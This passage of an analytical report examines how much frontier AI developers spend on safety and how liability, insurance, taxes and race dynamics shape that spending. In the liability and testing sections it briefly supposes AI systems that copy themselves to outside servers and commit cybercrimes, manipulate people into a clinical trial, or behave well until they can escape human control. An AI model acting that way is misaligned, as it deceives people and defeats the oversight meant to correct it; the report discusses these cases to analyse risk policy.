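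That conclusion is too strong for the data. A reader of the cross-post pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program did not cover. The omission makes Anthropic's safety share too low, and it could also explain some or all of the decline if the company moved more of its safety writing to that blog over the years. Finke accepted the point and planned a second version. The study also offers another innocent explanation, that Anthropic may have begun to write more about products such as its coding tool while its safety research continued as before.

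A more basic problem with the comparison between companies is that a blog post and an indexed paper are different units. A company posts the few results it considers worth announcing to the public, while an index aims to list papers, including small ones of interest to a few specialists. One post might describe a year's work by 40 people, and one paper a month's work by two, but each counts once. For this reason, Finke thinks the Google DeepMind share is closer to the true division of researchers' time. Finke also thinks OpenAI sets a higher bar for a post than Anthropic does.

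OpenAI averages about six posts a year, so reclassifying one title would change the safety share in a typical year by about 17 percentage points. Rounding each paper's probability to 0 or 1 adds to the uncertainty. If the model gives each of ten papers a 40% chance of being about safety, the expected number of safety papers is four, but the rounded count is zero. Mixed-purpose work is likely to get middling probabilities like these, so the method is least reliable for such work.

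Another commenter objected that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its Gemini models, so safety makes up a smaller share of its papers than of its work on frontier AI. The commenter's second objection was that some safety researchers at the company, according to the study, find it harder to get permission to publish, which would lower the share further.

The commenter's other objection applies to every developer. They rarely publish research that helps improve frontier models, but they publish a good deal of safety work, which rivals can then use. Suppose a company has 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, and publishes five of each. Safety would make up half of its publications but a tenth of its research. Publication counts are therefore likely to overstate safety's share of frontier research, possibly by several times, and a rising share of safety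 publications may only mean that a company has become more secretive about capabilities.

The usual estimate is that about 2% of all AI research, including the much larger output of universities, concerns safety. It comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University and covers articles from 2017 to 2022, so it mostly predates the boom that followed ChatGPT. Most AI articles apply existing methods to problems such as reading medical scans or predicting crop yields, and few of those projects call for research on catastrophic risk, so the estimate is weak evidence about the choices of frontier developers.

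### Money from philanthropy and governments

Foundations and governments pay for some of the safety research that developers don't do. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page about how much money the field could use, gives these estimates for 2025:

| Source of money | Estimated safety spending in 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Frontier developers | $400–700 million |
| Philanthropic funders | $150–250 million |
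| Governments | $100–200 million |
| Universities | $50–100 million |
| Total | $700 million–$1.25 billion |

The page does not show how it reached these numbers, and its workforce estimates differ widely, so the numbers are best read as orders of magnitude. It estimates that 2,000 to 3,500 people work full-time on AI safety worldwide, but its summary of a companion page gives 1,100 in 2025. The government figure includes standards bodies and military work as well as testing institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute, so the institutes themselves receive less than $100–200 million. Universities may spend some of the philanthropic money, in which case the total counts those grants twice. Without universities, funding from outside the developers is $250–450 million.

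Developers' research budgets are the natural comparison for outside safety funding. In the second quarter of 2025, Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure at an annual rate of about $5.6 billion. If 60% of that went to research, as Epoch AI estimated for the year, its research compute cost about $3.3 billion a year. All the philanthropic and government money for safety would have equalled 7% to 14% of that one company's spending on research compute.

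By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, and the same 60% for research compute would come to about $24 billion. *Safety Spending at Scale* puts annual growth at 20–30% for philanthropy and 50–100% for governments, which would bring their combined total to between $330 million and $725 million in 2026. That is 1% to 3% of Anthropic's research compute, and a smaller share of its full research budget, which also includes salaries. Outside funding can double in a year and still fall quickly as a share of research spending.

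The developers' own safety spending has probably outgrown the 2025 estimates too. If safety work kept its July share, Anthropic spent a little under $440 million on safety compute in the third quarter of 2026, which is within the range the wiki page gives for all developers combined for all of 2025.

A comparison in dollars understates what outside funders buy. *Safety Spending at Scale* puts a senior researcher's pay at $800,000 to $2 million at a frontier company and $250,000 to $600,000 at an independent safety organisation. At those rates, a grant to an independent organisation buys about three times as much of a senior researcher's time as the same sum spent at a frontier company. It buys no more compute, however, and outside researchers may have less access to the newest models.

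### The 10,000 to 1 ratio

People often express the gap between capabilities and safety spending as a single ratio, and some of these ratios are far off. One online reference page puts capabilities investment at 10,000 times safety funding, but it cites more than $100 billion for capabilities and $250–400 million for safety. Dividing $100 billion by the safety figures gives a ratio between 250 to 1 and 400 to 1. At that level of safety funding, a ratio of 10,000 to 1 would require worldwide investment in AI capabilities of $2.5–4 trillion a year.

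*Safety Spending at Scale* also starts from more than $100 billion, but divides that by its larger safety total, which includes the developers' own work. It reports a ratio between 100 to 1 and 150 to 1. With exactly $100 billion, its inputs give a ratio between 80 to 1 and about 143 to 1.

The $100 billion is a poor measure of what frontier developers spend on capability work. It covers investment in AI as a whole, including data centres that serve customers, and many of the chips in those data centres belong to companies that don't build frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta probably used less than half.

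Suppose, then, that half of the $100 billion paid for frontier developers' compute and that 60% of their compute went to research. That leaves $30 billion. These are generous round numbers, and a share of the world's chips is only a rough guide to a share of investment, but they show how far the ratio depends on what goes into it:

| Capability side | Safety side | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 billion, all AI investment | $250–400 million | 250–400 to 1 |
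| $100 billion, all AI investment | $700 million–$1.25 billion, including developers' own work | 80–143 to 1 |
| $30 billion, frontier research only | $700 million–$1.25 billion, including developers' own work | 24–43 to 1 |
| Anthropic's other research compute, one week | Anthropic's safety compute, same week | 16 to 1 |

The ratio falls by a factor of at least 15 from the top row to the bottom one, mostly because the rows measure different things. The bottom row compares research compute with research compute at one company in the same week, but it covers only a developer that may do more safety work than its rivals. The rows with all AI investment measure how much society spends on building and running AI for every dollar it spends on making AI safe. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but it is weak evidence of how a developer divides its research budget.

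### Measured safety shares

The table below gives the available safety shares with the total behind each one. The shares of job openings are calculations from rounded percentages.

| What counts as safety | Denominator | Date | Safety share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety work, without mixed-purpose work or classifiers | Anthropic's research compute | July 13–20, 2026 | About 6% | EconoTimes |
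| The same work | All Anthropic's compute | First half of 2026 and July 2026 combined | About 4.4%, a rough calculation | EconoTimes and Gan |
| Full-time safety staff | More than 11,000 staff at four developers | March 2026 | 3.4% | Mentat, relaying Olson |
| Full-time safety staff | About 4,500 staff at OpenAI | March 2026 | About 4.4% | Mentat and Intelligibberish |
| Safety and alignment roles | About 430 openings at Anthropic | May 2026 | About 4% | *What frontier AI labs are actually building* |
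| Those roles plus trust and safety | About 430 openings at Anthropic | May 2026 | About 15% | *What frontier AI labs are actually building* |
| Trust-and-safety roles | About 670 openings at OpenAI | May 2026 | About 9% | *What frontier AI labs are actually building* |
| Safety and alignment roles | About 67 openings at Google DeepMind | May 2026 | About 9% | *What frontier AI labs are actually building* |
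| Titles that a language model classed as safety | 86 Anthropic posts | 2021–2025 | Falling | Finke |
| Titles that a language model classed as safety | 59 OpenAI posts | 2016–2025 | Rising | Finke |
| Titles that a language model classed as safety | 233 Google DeepMind papers | 2023–2025 | Rising slightly | Finke |
| Articles on AI safety | All AI research articles | 2017–2022 | About 2% | Emerging Technology Observatory |

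## Catastrophic harm that the developer does not pay for

The measured safety shares don't show whether developers spend too little on safety. A simple model from the economics of accidents compares how much a developer would spend in its own interest with how much society would want it to spend. The model applies to tail risk, a small probability of a very large loss.

### Private and social spending

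Suppose that a developer spends *s* on safety work, and that a catastrophe then happens with probability *p*(*s*), which falls as *s* rises. Let *L* be the most that the developer can lose, and let *D* be the whole harm, including everyone else's losses. A developer that considers only its own losses minimises the cost of safety work plus its expected loss:

*s* + *p*(*s*) × *L*

Society would want it to minimise

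*s* + *p*(*s*) × *D*.

The spending that minimises the first expression is the private optimum, and the spending that minimises the second is the social optimum. To calculate them, we need a formula for the probability. A convenient one is

*p*(*s*) = *p*₀ × exp(−*ks*),

where *p*₀ is the probability without any safety work and *k* is the effectiveness of the spending. If *s* is in billions of dollars and *k* is 0.5, each extra billion cuts the remaining probability by about 39%. A risk of 1% would fall to 0.61% after the first billion and 0.37% after the second.

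The developer gains from more safety work as long as another dollar reduces its expected loss by more than a dollar. That reduction is *k* × *p*₀ × *L* × exp(−*ks*), which shrinks as *s* grows. Setting it equal to 1 and solving for *s* gives the private optimum:

*s* = ln(*k* × *p*₀ × *L*) / *k*

The social optimum is the same formula with *D* in place of *L*.

As an example, in billions of dollars, let *L* be 1,750, roughly Anthropic's value after its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. Let *D* be 16,000, an estimate of the COVID-19 pandemic's cost to the United States, which Friedman uses as a reference point for an AI catastrophe. If *k* is 0.5 and *p*₀ is 1%, the developer spends ln(8.75) / 0.5, or about $4.3 billion. The best amount for society is ln(80) / 0.5, or about $8.8 billion. The values of *k* and *p*₀ are invented, so these results are not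 estimates of what Anthropic should spend.

The selfish developer in this example still does enough safety work to cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to about 0.11%. This lowers the expected harm to society from $160 billion to about $18 billion. Spending another $4.4 billion on safety would lower it to $2 billion, leaving society about $12 billion better off after paying for the extra work.

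Subtracting one formula from the other gives the size of the shortfall:

ln(*D* / *L*) / *k*

The starting risk *p*₀ cancels out of the shortfall, provided that it is high enough for the developer to spend anything. Two people who disagree about how dangerous AI is could therefore agree about the shortfall. It depends on how effective safety work is and on the ratio of the whole harm to the developer's own loss. That ratio is about nine here, so at the private optimum the next dollar of safety work saves the developer one dollar and society about nine.

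A poorer company would spend less on safety because it has less to lose, even though its system could be just as dangerous as Anthropic's. With $500 billion at stake, it would spend $1.8 billion. With $200 billion or less, it would spend nothing, since even the first dollar would reduce its own expected loss by no more than a dollar.

The size of the shortfall also depends on the formula for *p*(*s*). Suppose instead that the probability is *p*₀ / (1 + *ks*). The first dollar is as effective as before, but later dollars are less so. The private optimum becomes (√(*k* × *p*₀ × *L*) − 1) / *k*, and the results change as follows:

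| Loss that the decision-maker counts | Spending with the exponential formula | Spending with the second formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $500 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.2 billion |
| $1,750 billion (the developer's own loss) | $4.3 billion | $3.9 billion |
| $16,000 billion (the whole harm) | $8.8 billion | $15.9 billion |

The shortfall grows from $4.4 billion to $12 billion, although the losses and the starting risk are the same. Nobody has measured either curve for AI safety work. The model is therefore much better evidence that a shortfall exists than of its size.

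Managers who care about other people would spend more on safety. Anthropic is legally required to weigh the interests of people its conduct affects, and according to its prospectus, trustees with no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of its board. If such a board counted each dollar of other people's losses as 10 cents, it would count a loss of $3,175 billion and spend $5.5 billion, which would close about a quarter of the shortfall. Even this small weight has a large effect in the model because the first extra dollars of safety work are the most effective.

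### Why liability leaves a shortfall

If courts made a developer pay for all the harm it caused, *L* would equal *D* and the shortfall would disappear. But a company that can't pay the full damages is judgment-proof, and damages beyond its means have no further effect on its incentives.

For a company as rich as Anthropic, this problem arises only in very large disasters. Friedman gives $125 billion as the estimated damage from Hurricane Katrina, and Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus. A pandemic that cost $16 trillion would be far more than it could pay for. Victims couldn't collect the $1,750 billion in the example, because most of a company's market value is a forecast of future profits, and few of those would survive such a disaster. Shareholders would lose that value without the victims receiving it. Using market value for *L* therefore gives a generous estimate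 of the company's incentive to be careful, and an even more generous estimate of what it could pay in compensation.

The best evidence that judgment-proof companies take less care comes from other industries. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes strong evidence of the effect in studies of environmental damage, including Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling companies. It also describes a theoretical effect in the other direction. A company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on precautions anyway, so precautions effectively cost it slightly less. But the discount is only as large as the probability of bankruptcy. At a 1% risk, a dollar of safety work would effectively cost the company 99 cents, which hardly affects a decision about tail risk.

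Even when the company has the money to pay, proving a case can be difficult. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence is the only clearly available route to liability for most AI harm in the United States. To prove negligence, the victim must show that the developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. In a car accident case, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, a court might ask whether a developer ran the usual safety tests, but not whether it should have built the system at all. If the usual tests are inadequate, a developer that passes them could cause great harm and owe nothing.

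Some harms also have too many causes for a lawsuit. Weil gives the example of a developer that publishes information about its system and helps others catch up with the leading labs. The leaders might then release new products carelessly, and one might injure someone. The victim could hardly sue the first developer, even though publishing the information had increased the risk.

In the model, doubt about whether a lawsuit would succeed lowers a developer's safety spending, just as being a smaller company does. If the developer in the example had only a 50% chance of losing everything after a catastrophe, its expected loss would halve and its safety spending would fall from $4.3 billion to $3 billion. With a 10% chance, it would spend nothing.

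Nobody could sue a developer after human extinction, and Weil notes that a lesser catastrophe could still disrupt society so badly that courts stopped working. In a letter to California lawmakers about SB 1047, the state's proposed AI safety law, Anthropic supported "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". Weil objects that a penalty imposed after a catastrophe can't deter a developer from risking one that would leave no working courts.

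### The limits of insurance

Companies normally buy insurance against losses they can't afford. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". If Anthropic is right, even a developer that wanted to insure the public against such a disaster might be unable to.

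Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is less than a thousandth of the $16 trillion in the example. Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without an upper limit. These promises move some of the harm back to the developer, but they are worth only as much as the company can pay.

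A prospectus mainly lists what shareholders could lose, so it is closer to a description of *L* than of *D*. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic's filing, which covers catastrophes, job losses and rogue AI agents as possible costs to the company. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document about the harm to everyone else. It would help outsiders estimate *D*, although it would not by itself make the company pay for that harm.

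### Taxes on the harm to others

A government could also try to close the shortfall with a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm that its decisions do to others. The economists Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles examine this idea for AI in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 working paper revised in 2024. In their model, a single developer chooses how ambitious a system to build. It can then test the system on a small group of users, release it to everyone or withdraw it. Part of the harm from each user falls on the whole population, including the developer.

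Suppose the population is 1,000 people, including the developer, and a licence sells for $100. If each licence is expected to do 1 cent of harm to every person, the total harm is $10 and society gains from the sale. At 50 cents of harm per person, the total is $500, five times what the licence is worth to its user. The developer would still sell it, because it receives $100 and suffers only 50 cents of the harm. The developer's interests align with society's again only when the harm exceeds $100 per person, because the developer's own share is then larger than the price it receives.

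The developer tests too little and releases too much, but Guerreiro and colleagues find that society may still prefer a more innovative system than the developer would build. Society can risk bolder designs if it can test them properly and withdraw them when necessary. So a developer that spends too little on safety isn't necessarily spending too much on capabilities.

A tax could charge the developer for the harm to the other 999 people, either in advance or after it happens. With unlimited liability and agreement about the risks, the two taxes work equally well, because a developer that pays for everyone else's losses makes the same decisions society would.

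Limited liability makes a tax charged after the harm ineffective. Suppose a system would earn $10 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $5,000 billion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, so the system should stay off the market. If the developer can't be charged more than its revenue, which is the limit Guerreiro and colleagues use, it expects to pay only 1% of $10 billion, or $0.1 billion, so it will release the system. A tax charged in advance would equal the expected harm of $50 billion. The limit would reduce this to $10 billion, but that would still take all the revenue and leave the developer no reason to release the system.

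The advance tax has a different weakness, which is that the developer and the regulator may disagree about the risk. The developer's belief about the risk affects how it estimates its own share of the harm, how much testing it wants to do and how ambitious a system it builds. A tax that corrected all of this would have to charge optimistic developers more, so the regulator would need to know what each developer believed. But developers would have an incentive to overstate their pessimism so that they pay less.

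This disagreement is a smaller problem than it sounds for the decision to release a finished system, because the regulator can set the advance tax by its own estimate of the harm to the other 999 people, whatever the developer believes. The disagreement then distorts only the developer's view of its own share of the harm, a thousandth of the total. A new version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), finds that even a regulator that can't observe the developer's beliefs can use an advance tax to get the release decision right. The tax still doesn't produce the right amount of testing. An optimistic developer expects the test to go well, so it sees more value in testing and may expose too many people to the system.

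Guerreiro and colleagues prefer mandatory testing followed by government approval. The regulator either allows an immediate release or limits the system to a test group and uses the results to approve or forbid a full release. In the 2024 revision, this policy doesn't guarantee the best outcome because a developer can still build something too risky. In the 2025 version, it does, partly because the developer has already designed the system and no longer chooses how ambitious to make it.

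Their model also assumes that harm grows with the number of users, so a small test does little damage. This is reasonable for a system that spreads false information, but less so for one that can cause a disaster on its own. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives the hypothetical example of an AI model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone can shut it down. A rule that takes effect at release would come too late to prevent those crimes.

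Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on November 30 for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Under his proposal, the government could block developers from training frontier models or using them internally, as well as from releasing them commercially.

### Developers who think the risk is small

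Disagreement about risk is also a rival explanation for low safety spending. In the first model, if a developer would pay for all $16,000 billion of harm but believed the starting risk was 0.1% when it was really 1%, it would spend ln(8) / 0.5, or about $4.2 billion. That is almost exactly what the selfish developer with accurate beliefs spends. An outsider who saw only the two budgets could not tell which company ignored the harm to others and which underestimated the danger.

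The two causes can also combine. A developer that considers only its own $1,750 billion and believes the risk is 0.1% would spend nothing.

Making developers pay for more of the harm can increase safety spending even when they are moderately optimistic about the risk. The moderately optimistic developer would go from spending nothing to spending $4.2 billion if it were liable for all the harm. But a developer that put the risk below 1 in 8,000 would still spend nothing. Only convincing evidence of the danger, or a safety requirement that applies regardless of the developer's beliefs, would change its behaviour.

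Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. One reason to expect this is that people who think a technology is dangerous are probably less likely to start a company that builds it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that overconfidence is common in young industries with many venture-backed startups. Some prominent AI researchers, including Yann LeCun, have dismissed the more serious worries as overblown.

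Simple optimism about AI can't explain why Anthropic put 6% of its research compute into safety. Nolan reports that its chief executive, Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts whose median estimate of the chance of an extinction-level event was 5%. Amodei's estimate is for AI in general, so he could still believe that Anthropic's own models are fairly safe. Optimism may explain more at companies whose leaders think the risk is negligible.

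### The objection that developers would die too

Some critics argue that the externality account fails for human extinction, because rational and well-informed developers would already want to prevent their own deaths. On this view, AI has external costs like any other technology, and its special problem is that nobody can predict its long-term effects. These critics would respond by studying those effects rather than taxing or punishing developers.

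A developer can share in a loss without taking all of it into account. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the developer suffers from the harm exactly as much as any other person but still releases systems that society would reject, because it counts only its own loss out of 1,000.

The first model gives the same result for extinction. Suppose each human life is worth $10 million, so the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. With *k* and *p*₀ as before, society would want the developer to spend about $25.8 billion on preventing extinction. Now suppose the developer has 5,000 staff and counts their lives as well as its market value. Their lives add $50 billion to the $1,750 billion it already had at stake, and its safety spending rises by only about $56 million, to $4.4 billion.

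People may value their own lives at far more than $10 million. If each of the 5,000 staff were valued at $1 billion, the developer's spending would rise substantially, to $7 billion. That is still less than a third of what society would want, even with everyone else's lives valued at only $10 million each. This calculation assumes the developer is perfectly informed about the risk, so ignorance can't explain its underspending.

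The critics are right that AI doesn't differ in kind from other technologies. The same formula applies to a chemical plant or a bank, and the shortfall depends on the ratio of the total harm to the owner's loss. That ratio may be close to one for a small factory leak, but it could be in the tens of thousands for a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity.

Ignorance about AI's effects is also a serious problem, but better forecasts wouldn't remove developers' incentive to ignore other people's losses.

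### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts can't collect full damages after the worst catastrophes, so Weil proposes that they charge developers for the risk beforehand. Developers would be strictly liable for the harm their systems cause, even if they had taken careful precautions, as people already are when they use dynamite or keep a tiger. If a smaller accident showed that a system could easily have caused an uninsurable catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that larger risk.

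In Weil's example, an AI system that runs a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers by honest means, so it manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer severe side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would compensate them for their injuries, and punitive damages would also reflect the danger of building a system that deceives people to reach its goals.

Whether punitive damages for near misses could work depends on how many near misses happen for each catastrophe. In the worked example, the developer already stands to lose $1.75 trillion of the $16 trillion, so punitive damages would have to cover the other $14.25 trillion. With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, the average award would be about $14 billion, which Anthropic could pay from the cash it had on hand. With only ten, the average award would be about $1.4 trillion, which is most of the company's market value.

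Weil accepts that the proposal is weak if warnings are rare. They might be especially rare for the most dangerous systems, because a capable system with harmful goals could behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Courts would also have to estimate the size and probability of a disaster that did not occur, and Weil hopes researchers will develop methods for this.

The damages give developers a reason to prevent near misses, but this helps only if the same work also prevents catastrophes. A developer might train away the small failures that lead to lawsuits without removing their cause, or hide them. It would then pay less in damages while the public faced the same risk.

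Developers might object that strict liability would slow innovation. Weil replies that it would discourage a product only when the product's expected harm began to rival its benefits, which is when society should want caution. The risk that developers would move to countries with weaker laws is harder to answer. A foreign developer could still be liable for harm in a country with strict laws, but victims might be unable to collect if it had few assets there. Liability also gives a developer little reason to do research whose safety benefits go mainly to other companies.

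### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay for part of the risk before anything went wrong. Insurers would charge careless companies more than careful ones, so each company would save money by reducing its risk. The insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof company gains little by insuring against damages it would never have to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites evidence from environmental risks that such requirements can improve outcomes.

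In the model, requiring a developer to insure against another $100 billion of harm would add $100 billion to the loss it counts, provided the premium matched the risk and the catastrophe would ruin the company anyway. A developer worth $1,750 billion would increase its safety spending by about $110 million, or less than 3%. A developer worth $250 billion would increase it from about $450 million to $1.1 billion. The requirement would therefore have the most effect on companies with less to lose. For the richer developer to count the whole harm, it would need $14,250 billion of cover, and Anthropic's warning about the insurance industry's capacity suggests that insurers could not offer close to that amount.

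Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays part of the damages. To prevent this, an insurer has to monitor how careful a developer is and adjust the premium accordingly. Both are hard for a new technology with few past disasters. Critics of insurance as a form of regulation point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged customers to hide information.

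*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes an insurance requirement limited to catastrophic risks, with one specialised insurer for the few leading developers, ideally a mutual that its customers own together. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it owned alone, because it would still bear the risk itself. The paper's author works for a company that insures AI risks, which is a reason for some caution about the paper's support for the idea, although the company did not fund the research.

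A government could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Theoretical research is divided, but asset requirements may work better when a company mainly controls the probability of an accident, and insurance may work better when the company mainly controls the size of the accident. Safety work on frontier models affects both, because a developer can try to prevent its systems from helping with a biological weapon and can limit how far a faulty system spreads.

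### Shared liability among developers

Friedman proposes that if a catastrophe cost more than the company that caused it could pay, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which a regulator could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The idea comes from the associations of American insurers that pay claims when a member becomes insolvent.

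This would increase the money available to victims, but it would not directly change the incentives of the company that caused the catastrophe, which could still lose no more than everything it had. The extra safety spending would have to come from pressure by the other companies, which would want to prevent an accident they might have to pay for. Friedman suggests that they might agree on safety practices and third-party audits, and share tools for controlling AI systems.

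With five developers worth $1,750 billion each, the industry would have $8,750 billion at stake. If the other four could make the fifth act as if all of that were its own, it would spend about $7.6 billion on safety work, compared with $4.3 billion if it considered only its own worth and a social optimum of $8.8 billion. This is the best case, because it assumes the other four know what the fifth is doing and can make it change.

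A company may take more risks if its rivals will pay for its mistakes. Friedman's main answer to this objection is that the rivals would pay only after the responsible company had used up all its money. That company would lose as much as it does now, and the industry would bear the additional cost rather than the victims.

But Friedman would consider exceptions, for example to save a company that was close to a major safety breakthrough. A developer that expected to keep half its value after a catastrophe would have only $875 billion at stake, and in the model its safety spending would fall to $3 billion. Friedman suggests the company could repay the others over time, which would restore some of the incentive to spend on safety.

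The formula for riskiness has a similar weakness. Computing power, model size and revenue measure how large a developer is, but none of them falls when the developer does more safety work. Two companies of the same size would owe the same amount even if one was much more careful. A better formula would have to measure care, and regulators would then face the same difficulty as insurers.

Shared liability also depends on courts finding someone responsible, as Friedman acknowledges. If victims can't prove negligence, there is no unpaid judgment for the other developers to cover. The agreements Friedman hopes for would be among competitors, so the proposal includes an optional antitrust exemption.

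## Competition to lead the market

Liability and insurance make a catastrophe more expensive for the developer that causes it, but they don't change the reward for being ahead. If customers and investors prefer whichever company has the best model, a developer that spends an extra month on testing pays its testers' salaries and also risks letting a rival take the lead. This competition is a contest in which the prize, market leadership, goes to whoever is ahead.

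Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in AI spending over five years. Mills argues that frontier developers will have to outpace their competitors to profit from that investment.

### Why a shared disaster does not stop a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early and influential model of an AI race in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains and extends it. In the model, several teams compete to build AI powerful enough to transform society. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could work without precautions, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster,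 which would leave every team with nothing.

The teams also dislike losing to each other, which is called "enmity" in the model. An enmity of 0 means a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, and 1 means a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.1 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than 0.5. Winning is then worth almost 0.5 to the follower, while losing is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3, so it will cut its safety and win. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.2, where the follower would have to go below 0.1 to win and would gain nothing by doing so. The leader then wins, but at a safety level of 0.2 the chance of disaster is 80%.

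If both teams had chosen full safety, the leader would still have won by the same 0.1 with no risk of disaster, so the race makes both teams worse off.

In general, when the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they narrow the average gap between the best team and the next best. If enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, the average chance of disaster is 80% with two teams and 90% with five.

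In the model, safety work always slows a team down. This assumption is reasonable for a long test before release, but much less reasonable for mixed-purpose work such as training on human feedback, which a developer has commercial reasons to do even in a race.

Bova and colleagues study windfall clauses, in which developers promise in advance to give part of any extremely large profits to good causes, making it less painful to lose the race. If developers pledge half of the prize and regard a donation to those causes as 40% as bad as a disaster, enmity in the two-team example would in effect fall from 0.5 to about 0.31, and the winner's safety would rise from 0.2 to 0.32. Developers gain most from such a clause when the race is most dangerous. The obvious weakness is enforcement, since a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

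*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts a larger share into speed. If there are enough firms, they race even though the expected value of success is negative.

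Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that stays out of the race suffers from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. For example, suppose that four firms each have a 25% chance of winning $100 billion, which is worth $25 billion on average, and that a catastrophe would cost each of them $60 billion. If all four race, the probability of catastrophe is 40%. Each firm then expects 60% of $25 billion minus 40% of $60 billion, which is a loss of $9 billion. If one firm drops out and the risk falls only to 38%, that firm expects to lose 38% of $60 billion, or $22.8 billion. Each firm therefore keeps racing, although all four would be better off if nobody raced.

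A larger catastrophe would persuade the firm to quit only if quitting made the catastrophe less likely, because otherwise the firm would face the same expected loss whether or not it quit. In this example, quitting lowers the risk by two percentage points, so the firm would quit if it stood to lose more than $750 billion.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes such a race, in which the size of the catastrophe does not affect any player's decision. It cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon with the opposite result, that restraint is stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Players in that model decide whether to start a race, while those in *Strategic Preemption* are already racing and assume their rival will accelerate. The leading AI developers are also already racing, but they are few enough that each can probably still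 affect the total risk.

### The cost of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the effect of the contest from the effect of the harm developers do to each other. In its model, three developers go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three.

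Slower progress gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also adds months of exposure to dangerous systems. In Gan's main scenario, the extra safety knowledge matters more than the added exposure, so delay reduces the risk.

The model measures risk by the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so 1% a month for a year gives a total hazard of 0.12, which corresponds to a probability of about 11%. The value of a month is how much the total hazard falls if all three developers arrive one month later. A developer accepts the delay only if the value of a month reaches a level Gan calls the hurdle.

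The hurdle for one developer in a race follows in three steps.

1. **Discounting.** Money that arrives a month later is worth 0.25% less to the developer.
2. **The prize.** Three developers that are level each have a one-third chance of winning. A month's delay lowers this chance by about 1.7 percentage points, or a twentieth of its value. The prize makes up half of the developer's expected payoff, so the delay costs it another 2.5%.
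3. **The hazard.** Each developer causes a third of the total hazard. If only one of them delays, the hazard falls by only a third as much as it would if all three did. The value of a month must therefore be three times the developer's own cost of delay.

The cost is 2.75%, so the hurdle is 8.25% a month, which Gan rounds to 8.3%. The general formula is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a head start helps. At its value of 0.075, a lead of one year multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

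The hurdle is much lower for a common rule that binds every developer. All developers are delayed together, so no one's chance of winning changes, and the hazard falls by the full amount. The hurdle then reflects only discounting, at 0.25% a month. Gan divides the hurdle for a racing developer into this 0.25%, 0.50% for the hazard externality (the risk that each developer imposes on the other two), and 7.5% for the contest.

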